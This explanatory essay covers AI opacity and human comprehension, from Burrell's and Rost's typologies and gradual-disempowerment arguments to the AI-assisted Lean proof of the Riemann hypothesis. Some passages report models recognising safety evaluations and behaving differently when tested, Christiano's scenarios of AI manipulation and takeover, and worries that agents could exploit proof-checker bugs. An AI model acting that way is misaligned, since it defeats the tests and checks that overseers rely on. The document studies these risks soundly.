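# The widening gap between AI-run systems and human comprehension

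## What does it mean to understand the systems a society runs on, and what makes them opaque?

Societies depend on large systems, such as markets, courts, tax offices and power grids, that most of their members could not explain. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to these systems. AI programs now prove theorems, design devices, write software and take part in trading and administration, and some of what they produce works although nobody can say why. Researchers in computer science, law, political theory and philosophy now study the gap between such systems and human comprehension. They often use the terms *legibility*, meaning how well the people who depend on or oversee a system can read and understand it, and *opacity*, meaning a lack of legibility, whatever its cause.

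Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers choose the layout and the data, then an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and a programmer who opens the file finds only the numbers. Developers also build networks into AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. An agent might search a database, write and run a program, and then place an order. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in enough detail for a computer to check every step, usually with a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean.

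### Predicting, verifying, controlling, understanding

People who complain that "nobody understands" a system may mean that nobody can predict it, verify it, control it, or explain it, which are different complaints. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. A loan officer who has watched the model for years may predict its verdicts rather well without knowing why it reaches them. A statistician can verify that the model meets a requirement (say, that no more than 4 per cent of approved borrowers default) by checking it against past loans, without looking inside it. The branch manager can control the model by overruling a verdict or switching it off. None of these people understands the model. To understand it, they would need to know enough about why it works to explain a verdict, predict what would change it, and repair the model when it goes wrong.

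Formal proof is the purest case of verification without understanding, because a computer can certify every line of a proof whose reader has no idea why the theorem is true. Control without understanding is common in government. A regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six arrangements for governing AI and similar technologies against standards from political theory. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" on the power to correct or halt what it oversees, because it can recall any of the 1,250 or more AI medical devices on the market. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models, is rated "failing" on the same standard. Its staff may learn a great deal about a model and still have no power to stop its release. The ratings are one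 person's judgement, but the legal powers are a matter of fact.

Without understanding a system, people also have only crude control over it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it, though always refusing would permanently close off a large range of things AI could do for them. They are in control either way, but they cannot improve the design or say which part of it they object to.

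### Understandable to whom?

A system that baffles every customer may be clear to its engineers, so when we say that a system isn't understood, we have to specify who doesn't understand it. How many people need to understand it depends on what the understanding is for. Among the standards that Rost applies, legitimacy is the most demanding, since on one influential view (John Rawls's) everyone bound by a decision must be able to follow the reasons for it. Protection from arbitrary power requires somewhat less, in that the people affected must understand what is happening to them well enough to contest it. Accountability requires only a competent forum, such as a court or a committee, that can follow the conduct in question.

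An institution or a whole economy can understand something that no individual in it does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas. None of them could describe the whole chain, but each link has someone who understands it and can fix it, which is enough to keep coffee reaching customers. An institution can still fall short if it has too few experts. According to Rost, FDA reviewers can assess any single device, but the full portfolio strains their capacity. The worry specific to AI is that nobody will understand some link in the chain, because an AI system did the reasoning there and no person followed it.

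### Legibility, and its reversal

The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the term legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how grand schemes to improve human life have failed. Scott writes that the premodern state was "partially blind". Its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity, and could not translate what they did know into a common measure, so their interventions often defeated themselves. States then reorganized society to make it legible to officials. They imposed permanent surnames and standard weights and measures, and drew up cadastral maps, which record who holds each piece of land so that the treasury can tax it.

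Scott compares these simplifications to abridged maps, which showed only the part of social life that interested officials. They also changed what they showed, because state power backed them. A cadastral map, which recorded who held the land, helped create the system of landholding it was supposed to describe, because its categories had the force of law.

Scott's officials were outsiders trying to understand a complex local society, but with AI, the members of a society are the outsiders, trying to understand the systems that govern them. Scott's account suggests some caution about what success would look like, because every readable version of a system serves some reader's purpose and leaves out what that reader did not ask about. A one-page summary of a credit model is an abridged map in this sense. Unlike Scott's officials, though, people outside an AI system usually lack the power to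 simplify it. A treasury could make villages conform to its map, but a borrower cannot make a bank adopt a model simple enough to understand unless a legislature requires it.

### What the loss could lead to

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest argument that a society could lose control of its systems in this way without any single disaster. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, with no sudden takeover. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states more or less deliver what people want, and that people keep them doing so in two ways. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought, a dependence that is easy to miss because it has always been there. Pay for labour has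 taken about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output, so an economy that ignored people would have no workers or customers.

If AI does the work, that need fades, and the implicit route fades with it. AI systems may also follow the existing bad incentives in markets and governments more effectively than people did. Problems in one system then spread to the others, since companies can use economic power to shape policy and use policy to gain more economic power. By the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

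Much of this can happen without any loss of comprehension. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as oil-funded states already do, even if the citizens see exactly what is happening. Automated forces would remove the check that human soldiers provide because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, and anyone can understand how. Lost comprehension matters to the explicit route and to any attempt at repair. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for close oversight, and in their more extreme scenario markets become so complicated that people can neither make informed economic decisions nor regulate. Citizens struggle to criticise state decisions that they cannot follow, and officials who want to review an AI system's reasoning may need more AI to do it. Law itself could come to suit machines better than human readers,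 much as the simplification Scott describes suited officials, so that a citizen needs an AI system to find out what she may do.

So the argument would hold even if people could fully understand every AI-run market, because they would still lose the leverage of being needed. Understanding would preserve their chance to notice the loss in time and to use their votes and laws effectively, so Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring AI outputs in fields such as law and science to meet a high standard of human understandability. They offer little evidence for the steps of the argument that depend on comprehension. There they mostly describe what "might" or "could" happen, while their historical evidence, such as the oil states, concerns the steps about dependence. They do suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it, which would be a start.

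Comprehension matters more in an earlier version of the story, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which begins by distinguishing goals that can be measured soon from goals that cannot. Trial and error will find a way to make Bob vote for Alice, but it will not help Bob work out whether he should, because no quick signal marks the right answer. Progress on such questions depends on understanding what one is doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it makes it easier to pursue whatever is easy to measure. In the story, the police drive down reported crime, which is not the same as crime, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers.

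For a while, people notice problems with the measures and fix them. But Christiano argues that as the whole system grows more complex, fixing the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, guided by another measurable target. At that point, people can no longer correct the system because they no longer understand it. This also shows a weakness in verification, which can only establish that a system meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is a poor stand-in for what people want, the system can pass every test and still go wrong.

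In the discussion beneath the post, Christiano added that after things had already gone badly wrong, video footage of the world might still look fine, and that to see the problem people would have to engage with "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension". Carl Shulman doubted that such a stage would last. He argued that people would either have reasonably trustworthy AI, which they would use to build better AI and undo the manipulation, or soon lose control altogether. Christiano conceded that the period could be brief, and said his median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe. Shulman's objection is serious because it means people need not make sense of the economy unaided if they have AI that will interpret it honestly for them, but it leaves open how they would know the AI was honest. Christiano's view of the danger has stayed much the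 same. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes the most likely risk scenarios as ones where very few humans understand the most important domains.

### Three sources of opacity, and a refused loan

Neither argument goes far into why people fail to understand a system. The usual starting point for that question is Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment by companies and states, technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialist skill), and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which handles very many variables at once, and the scale on which people reason. *Suspect AI* (Wright, 2020) quotes Burrell at length. The distinction is useful because each source calls for a different remedy, as a single refused loan can show.

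Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a loan to replace her van and the bank's model rejects her application. When she asks why, the bank says its model is confidential. Somebody at the bank could tell her more but will not. She needs a way to compel the bank to explain, either through a court or through a statute such as the EU's AI Act, which creates a right to explanation. Failing that, she needs an auditor with the power to inspect the model on her behalf.

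Now suppose the bank gives way and sends her everything: the code, the list of inputs, the numbers inside the network. She is hardly better off, since she cannot read any of it, and more compulsion will not help. She needs somebody who can read it for her, perhaps an advice centre with a statistician on call. (Teaching more people to read code would also help, though not in time for the van.)

The statistician spends a week on the file. He reports that the model combines six hundred variables, that irregular income counts against an applicant only when it occurs with a recent change of address and a certain pattern of card use, and that any one-sentence reason for the refusal would be false. The bank is hiding nothing and the statistician is competent, so the remaining obstacle is the model's complexity. The bank could replace the network with a scoring rule that uses a dozen variables. Researchers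 could try to extract a faithful explanation from the existing network. Or a regulator could give up on reasons and check the model's error rates, which would replace understanding with verification.

Burrell's scheme applies most naturally to systems that work. Wright studied one whose effectiveness is doubtful. Vibraimage, a Russian-developed product, converts tiny movements of a person's head on video into scores for aggression, stress, charm and so on. A company director in Tokyo told Wright that he had scored 52.4 for aggression, a little above the normal range of 20 to 50. Security services used the product at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and at the time of Wright's study the electronics company NEC was using it to vet staff at Japanese nuclear power stations. Wright found no reliable evidence that it works, and concluded that its authority and commercial value come from its opacity.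 Its customers needed a test of whether the scores track anything before they needed an explanation of the algorithm.

### Extensions: unsurveyable processes and systems that react

Burrell's third source of opacity resembles an idea in the philosophy of science. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation, called a process opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on its result, and *essentially* opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. A simulation that runs through trillions of operations is essentially opaque to humans, because nobody lives long enough to examine each one. People may still be able to understand such a process at a coarser level. A meteorologist cannot examine every operation behind a forecast, yet she can often explain why a storm will turn north.

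Rost cites Humphreys's view that simulation put people in a new position with regard to knowledge, rather than a harder version of an old one. Rost then extends Burrell's approach from algorithms to the institutions that govern AI, and lists six forms of opacity.

| Form of opacity | Where it comes from | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner withholds information | Sentencing software under trade secrecy | Yes |
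| Complexity | There is more to review than reviewers can manage | The FDA's 1,250 or more AI devices | In part |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications | The EU's AI Act | In part |
| Epistemic | The field lacks the means of checking that another field has | Inspectors can count centrifuges, but not AI capabilities | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects a test and behaves differently | The most capable AI models under evaluation | No |
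| Self-referential | The developer designs, runs and interprets its own checks | Voluntary commitments by AI laboratories | No |

The adversarial form of opacity adds the most to Burrell's account. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. If the plumber's bank used an AI agent that could tell an audit from a real application, the statistician's week with test cases would reveal little about how the agent had treated the plumber. Even full access to the agent's inner numbers might not be enough to find out.

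Rost separates the first four forms, in which opacity is a fixed feature of the surroundings, though reform can change it, from the later ones, in which the overseen party reacts to oversight or conducts it. The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because Rost says that disclosure already fails at the fourth form. Six cases also cannot establish Rost's larger claim, that opacity changes in kind as AI grows more capable. The most capable systems in the sample have the weakest institutions around them, and Rost acknowledges that the effects of capability and weak institutions cannot be separated. One comparison favours the institutional explanation, because the FDA oversees more complex technology than the courts that use sentencing software but shows strain on one of the six standards, compared with three for the courts.

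### Opacity as somebody's choice

Secrecy is by definition a choice, and the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that much other opacity is also a choice that serves whoever makes it. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has interests of its own and is hard to monitor. Here the public is the principal, and the agent is the bank, public body or software company that makes decisions by algorithm. These decision-makers usually defend opacity by saying that disclosure would let people game the system, that the algorithm is a trade secret, or that the technology is inscrutable. Cofone and Strandburg think nobody should take any of these defenses at face value.

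The gaming defence is that applicants would cheat if they knew how the system worked. The two argue that disclosure seriously raises this risk only if four conditions hold together. The model must rely on loose stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure, the disclosure must concern traits people can change, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must raise the score without making the applicant more deserving. The plumber cannot change her age, and if she pays off a debt to improve her score, she also becomes a safer borrower. If disclosing a detail would help applicants cheat, the bank can still show it to an auditor.

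Trade secrecy exists to let innovators recover their investment before rivals copy them. That purpose is missing when a public body builds a system for its own use, and weak when it pays a contractor to design one. New York City's school officials still cite trade secrecy, along with the risk that people would game the system, as reasons for withholding the details of the lottery that assigns children to schools. Trade secrets are ordinarily limited because a manufacturer can buy a rival's product and take it apart. That limit fails for a lender's system, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and no competitor can collect them.

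The most important defence for AI is inscrutability, the claim that the model is too complex for anyone to explain. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the decision-maker chose the model, and that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. They add that even the owner of an inscrutable model can disclose its objective, training data and pattern of errors. If the errors are mostly in one direction, or differ sharply between social groups, they think the law should presume that more disclosure is required unless the decision-maker can justify the pattern.

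For systems that score people, the evidence largely supports their argument. Rost reports that COMPAS, a program US courts use in sentencing, predicts reoffending little better than untrained volunteers do. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if its owner allowed access. Vibraimage supports the argument even more strongly.

Language models and AI agents are harder cases. Cofone and Strandburg extend their framework to both, but the claim that a readable alternative performs nearly as well applies best to prediction tasks like credit scoring. No dozen-variable rule can write software or negotiate a contract, so a company that deploys an agent for such work has not rejected a readable system that could do the same job. The company still chose to use the agent, and may well profit from its opacity, but an order to disclose everything would leave the public with material it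 could not interpret. Rost makes the general objection that principal-agent accounts assume the principal could understand the agent's conduct if given the information. That assumption fails when the principal lacks the ability to understand it, even with the information.

Competition also limits how free the choice is. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand more over to AI. If a bank's rivals price loans more accurately with opaque models, the bank may not keep its readable one for long, even if its managers would prefer to. A disclosure duty on every bank in the country would remove much of that pressure, though it would not bind lenders abroad.

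## How much of its own technology did humanity understand before AI?

Long before AI did much of society's work, people complained that nobody understood modern technology. Whether AI has widened the gap depends on how wide it already was. In 1977 the scholar Thomas Homer-Dixon visited a particle accelerator in Strasbourg and asked whether anybody there understood the whole machine. A scientist told him that "no one understands this machine completely". The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman retells the story in *Tech’s Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (2016), an extract from his book *Overcomplicated*.

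### How systems outgrow their makers

In KPBS's *Welcome To The Entanglement*, the philosopher Alva Noë sums up the message of Arbesman's book as the idea that no living person understands everything that people make. Arbesman makes the stronger claim that in many cases even the people who build and maintain a system every day can no longer fully understand it. *The Rise of the Kluges* (Alexander, 2016), a review of the book, lists the three processes he blames: accretion, interconnection and the handling of "edge cases", rare events that a system must still deal with.

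A hypothetical airline wrote its booking program in the 1970s for domestic flights. Its programmers later added foreign currencies, then frequent-flyer points. They had to fit each addition around the old code, a process called accretion, because the airline could not stop selling tickets while somebody rewrote the program. The airline then connected the program to its partners, airports and travel websites, and a change at any of them could now break it. The programmers also kept adding special rules, such as one for a baby who turns two between the outward and return flights and so needs a seat on the way back. Each rule made sense to whoever wrote it, but after forty years nobody can say what all the rules do together or which are safe to delete, so Arbesman thinks simplifying such a system is next to impossible.

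Arbesman's chief example is 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the Wall Street Journal's website went down. People on Twitter suspected China or the hacker group Anonymous. He thought the more likely cause was "a lot of buggy software that no one fully grasped". The publisher's description of his book *Overcomplicated* lists the exchange's halt among events whose causes "still elude us".

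The exchange explained the halt the same day, in a statement quoted in SC Magazine's *NYSE provides additional info on recent trade-halting 'configuration issue'*. On the Tuesday evening, its staff had installed new software on one trading unit ahead of an industry test, but the gateways through which customers connect lacked the matching configuration. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) reconstructs the morning that followed. Monitoring systems began to issue alerts at about 10:45, and by 11:14 the trouble had reached 22 of the 25 main trading units. At 11:27 the exchange's president ordered a halt, which took effect at 11:32 and lasted about three and a half hours. United's failure also had a mundane cause. Quanta Magazine's *The New Laws of Explosive Networks* (2015) attributes it to a faulty network router,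 which grounded nearly 5,000 flights.

So people could explain both failures, but only afterwards. The exchange's engineers did not foresee how the new software would affect the gateways, but they found and fixed the fault within hours. The exchange then adopted standards for when lost connections should trigger a halt. This supports a weaker claim than Arbesman's. Builders of large systems could not predict every way those systems might fail, but they could often trace the cause after a failure.

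Toyota is a better case for Arbesman. Alexander contrasts it with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, a disaster that a committee traced to rubber seals called O-rings that had lost their flexibility in the cold. When Toyota was sued over cars that accelerated uncontrollably, outside experts examined the software and concluded that at least some of the deaths resulted from an unpredictable interaction between different pieces of it, not from a single broken part. But NASA engineers who had studied Toyota's electronics for the US government reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. This disagreement between competent investigators over whether a carmaker's code had killed anyone is perhaps better evidence for Arbesman than either finding.

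### The Entanglement

Arbesman's name for this condition, the Entanglement, comes from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who used it in a 2011 talk, *The Era of Entanglement*, and expanded on the idea in an essay, *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* (2016). Hillis writes that during the Enlightenment people learned that nature follows laws, and used those laws to build machines whose causes and effects they could trace. In his account, the digital computer was the high point of this approach but also began to undermine it, because programmers were building systems with emergent behaviour, which cannot be inferred from the individual parts. Corporations and governments had also grown beyond any one member's understanding. Hillis argues that people now deal with their own creations, which he calls "our own jungle", much as their ancestors dealt with nature, by coaxing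 and bargaining.

The essay is closer to a manifesto than a study, and it offers examples rather than measurements. One of the better examples is Wikipedia, which is too large and changes too fast for any contributor to read in full. As with the supply chain behind a cup of coffee, this need not matter much, because someone can read and correct any single article.

Arbesman recommends that people study technology as biologists study living things, by observing and experimenting without expecting to reduce it to an elegant model. Alexander largely agrees but disputes the history. He argues that scientists, physicists as well as biologists, gave up on complete understanding centuries ago, and that Newton succeeded partly because he admitted he did not know the source of gravity. If Alexander is right, people have never fully understood the world they lived in. By 2015, however, the gaps in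 their understanding had come to include things they had built themselves.

### When every part is understood and the whole still fails

The sociologist Charles Perrow had explained decades earlier how a system could surprise its builders. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. Engineers understood valves, lights and pumps well, but they had not anticipated this combination. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow called an accident arising from such an unanticipated combination a "system accident", to distinguish it from the ordinary failure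 of a component.

Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect one another "outside the normal production sequence", a phrase that *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes from the book. On an assembly line, a jam at one station holds up the next, and everyone can see why. In a reactor, a leak may wet an instrument unrelated to the leaking pipe, and the false reading then misleads someone in another room. Tight coupling means there is no slack between one event and the next, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

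Power grids are tightly coupled, so even a correct diagnosis of a failure may come too late to help. Brookings' *Securing an Infrastructure Too Complex to Understand* describes how a transmission line in Arizona failed during routine maintenance in September 2011. Within eleven minutes the disturbance spread across five grids, and millions of people in the United States and Mexico lost power. The stock exchange had more slack, which gives people time to act on a partial understanding. Its managers had 47 minutes between the first alerts and the halt, and by the SEC's account other trading centres and market participants began to stop sending it orders only six minutes after those alerts.

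Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding safeguards, but each safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Monitoring software can fail in a similar way. A bug in an Ohio power company's control room helped turn a manageable local fault into a regional blackout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How complexity science can help keep the lights on*.

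Perrow's conclusion is hard to test. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, however rare they are, so a long safe record does not count against him. The safety research paper *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* credits Perrow with recognising the real difficulties but argues that he was too pessimistic about dealing with them, and proposes designing for safety at the level of the whole system. The two sides disagree about whether people can prevent such accidents, but both accept that understanding each part of a system is not enough to understand the whole.

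### How much people thought they understood

Most people never see the design of the technology they depend on, and psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand even simple devices. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes this training, which used a crossbow to show what shallow (1), middling (4) and thorough (7) understanding look like. In the version that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account.

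Participants rated their original knowledge again after each of these stages. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports "a strong drop" in the ratings each time, and participants were often shocked at their own ignorance. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that people trying to explain a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may name only one or two correct components. Ratings hardly fell for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain the result.

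The illusion has held up well. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Its size and cause are less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may take "how does it work?" to mean "how do I use it?" If so, a high first rating is an honest answer to a different question. The drop in ratings after people try to explain a device also doesn't depend on their finding gaps in their knowledge of that device. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. In two of its three experiments, a comparison group copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Wilson points out that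 this group's ratings also fell, though by less. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from asking people twice.

People seem to count what others know as partly their own knowledge. Wilson cites experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which participants read about invented phenomena and rated their own understanding higher when told, falsely, that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to obtain. People could therefore go on feeling that they understood a technology after the last expert who could explain it had gone, as long as they believed that such an expert still existed.

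Scientists also rely on other people's understanding. Keil observes that most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become images, and that they trust colleagues who know the physics. Many philosophers defend such trust as reasonable. Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists also share the illusion of understanding more than they do, partly because they must judge fields outside their own competence and partly because journals set rules for reporting data and methods but not for explanations.

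### Parts that somebody could explain

Despite these gaps, most of the parts had a designer who could say what they were for. Hillis attributes this to how engineers work. They divide a task into functions and build a component for each, so it makes sense to ask what each component is supposed to do. Investigators rely on this when they take a failed machine apart. For example, someone had chosen the O-rings to seal a joint, and someone knew what configuration the exchange's gateways needed. The computer-assisted proofs of the 1970s were too long for anyone to check by hand, but the programmers could explain each step of their code.

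Old software is the most widespread exception. Banks, airlines and governments still run programs whose programmers have retired or died, often without leaving adequate notes. In April 2020, when unemployment claims surged in the pandemic, New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Owners keep such systems because they mostly work and replacing them is risky. In 2016, a power failure at Delta's Atlanta hub led to thousands of cancelled flights and losses of more than $100 million. RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated* (2016) still said that mothballing the airlines' "years-old computer systems" would be an overreaction. Old code was written the way it was for reasons, and a patient programmer can often recover some of them by reading it.

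Many drugs came into use before anyone knew how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for mania since the middle of the twentieth century and still debate how it works. Long before AI, doctors could use both drugs without understanding them because experience, and later controlled trials, showed what they did to patients.

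A few engineered things also had no reasons behind their design from the start. In the method Hillis calls evolutionary, a computer randomly varies many designs, keeps the ones that perform best, and repeats this over many generations. Simulated walking machines that evolved this way on the Connection Machine, an early supercomputer, exploited a rounding error in the hardware that the programmers did not know about. Hillis adds that it may be a mistake even to ask what a given line of an evolved program is for, since nobody put it there for a purpose.

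## Can a theorem be known if nobody can read its proof?

Mathematics used to be an unlikely field for results without explanations, because mathematicians accept a theorem only when somebody proves it, and a proof normally shows its readers why the theorem holds. In November 2026, mathematicians received a proof of the most famous open problem in their subject, but no person had read the whole proof.

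### The hypothesis and its proof

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), which become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Riemann connected this irregular pattern to what mathematicians now call the zeta function. The function takes each point of a plane (a complex number) to another point, and the points it takes to zero are its zeros. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line whose points have a first coordinate, or "real part", of 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that if the hypothesis is true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

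On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It had 17,374,215 lines of Lean, by the count in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, in 175,187 files. No paper came with it. The Chinese journalist Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files contained any comments.

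Alpöge said that he chose the direction and Claude proposed the key step, a long chain of "theta lifts", according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). (A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another.) Parts of the argument lay outside his expertise, so even he could not explain all of it. He also had a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which he held back as unreadable. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, but later admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

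### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a formal proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the only component that users have to trust, so they don't have to trust the proof's writer, whether a person or an AI model.

A successful check can still be misleading. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the theorem mathematicians have in mind? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors? Does the code prove exactly the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

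People have to answer the first question. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would be noticed. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof.

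The first question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built and vetted, already contained a definition a line or two long. It requires every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, other than the trivial zeros and the special point s = 1, to have real part 1/2. A mathematician who knows Lean can read that in a minute. Other theorems are much harder to state. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

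Computers can do most of the work on the other three questions, and they did it quickly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day after the release, reports that the system's maintainers had "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, and two separate programs had found the theorem it proves identical to Mathlib's statement. The volunteers had also exported the proof as inert data, so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere, and run it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker processed the whole export in 28 minutes.

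Users want several checkers because any one of them may have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, including some in Lean's own kernel, and people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner has never seen an agent do this without being asked to, but he responded to the worry by building con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

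The guarantee still depends partly on machines. Claude helped to write con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude's coding tool. The guarantee also holds only if set theory is consistent and the hardware works. But several unrelated programs would all have to miss an error in the same way, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. That is better evidence than referees can give for most long proofs written by people.

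On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the reactions, reports that about eight hours later several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Of the two proofs, Masullo's was the one people could read, but reading it had not exposed the problems that the models found.

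### Shorter, but still mostly unread

Volunteers first tried to shrink Alpöge's proof by deleting everything that the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this removed at most 8 per cent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. Most of the rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

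On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 15 million in the original, excluding blank lines and comments. The readable edition has about 300,000 and includes documentation for human readers. The next day, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same theorems and that six kernels accept it.

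Yu and Jia (2025) argued in *Truth Without Comprehension* that AI-generated proofs, unlike the longest human ones, might resist compression because they have little visible structure and cutting any step may break them. The failed trimming fits that prediction, but the rewrite doesn't, since it cut the length by a factor of nearly 200 in five days. At least in this case, most of the length came from how Claude and Alpöge had first written the argument down, not from the mathematics.

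Nobody knows how long a good account for human readers would be. Jay estimates under 1,300 pages by scaling down from 250,000, a figure Alpöge invented. The same calculation starting from 60,000 pages gives about 300. Both results assume that page count shrinks in proportion to lines of code, which it may not.

Mathematicians worked out the overall plan within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the argument, divides it into three parts. The first, and the hard one, establishes an upper limit of roughly x^(1/2) on certain weighted sums over the primes up to x, throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The second uses familiar analysis to rule out zeros of the zeta function to the right of the critical line, since such a zero would eventually push the sums above that limit. The third rules out zeros to the left,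 because the function's symmetry would give any such zero a mirror image on the right.

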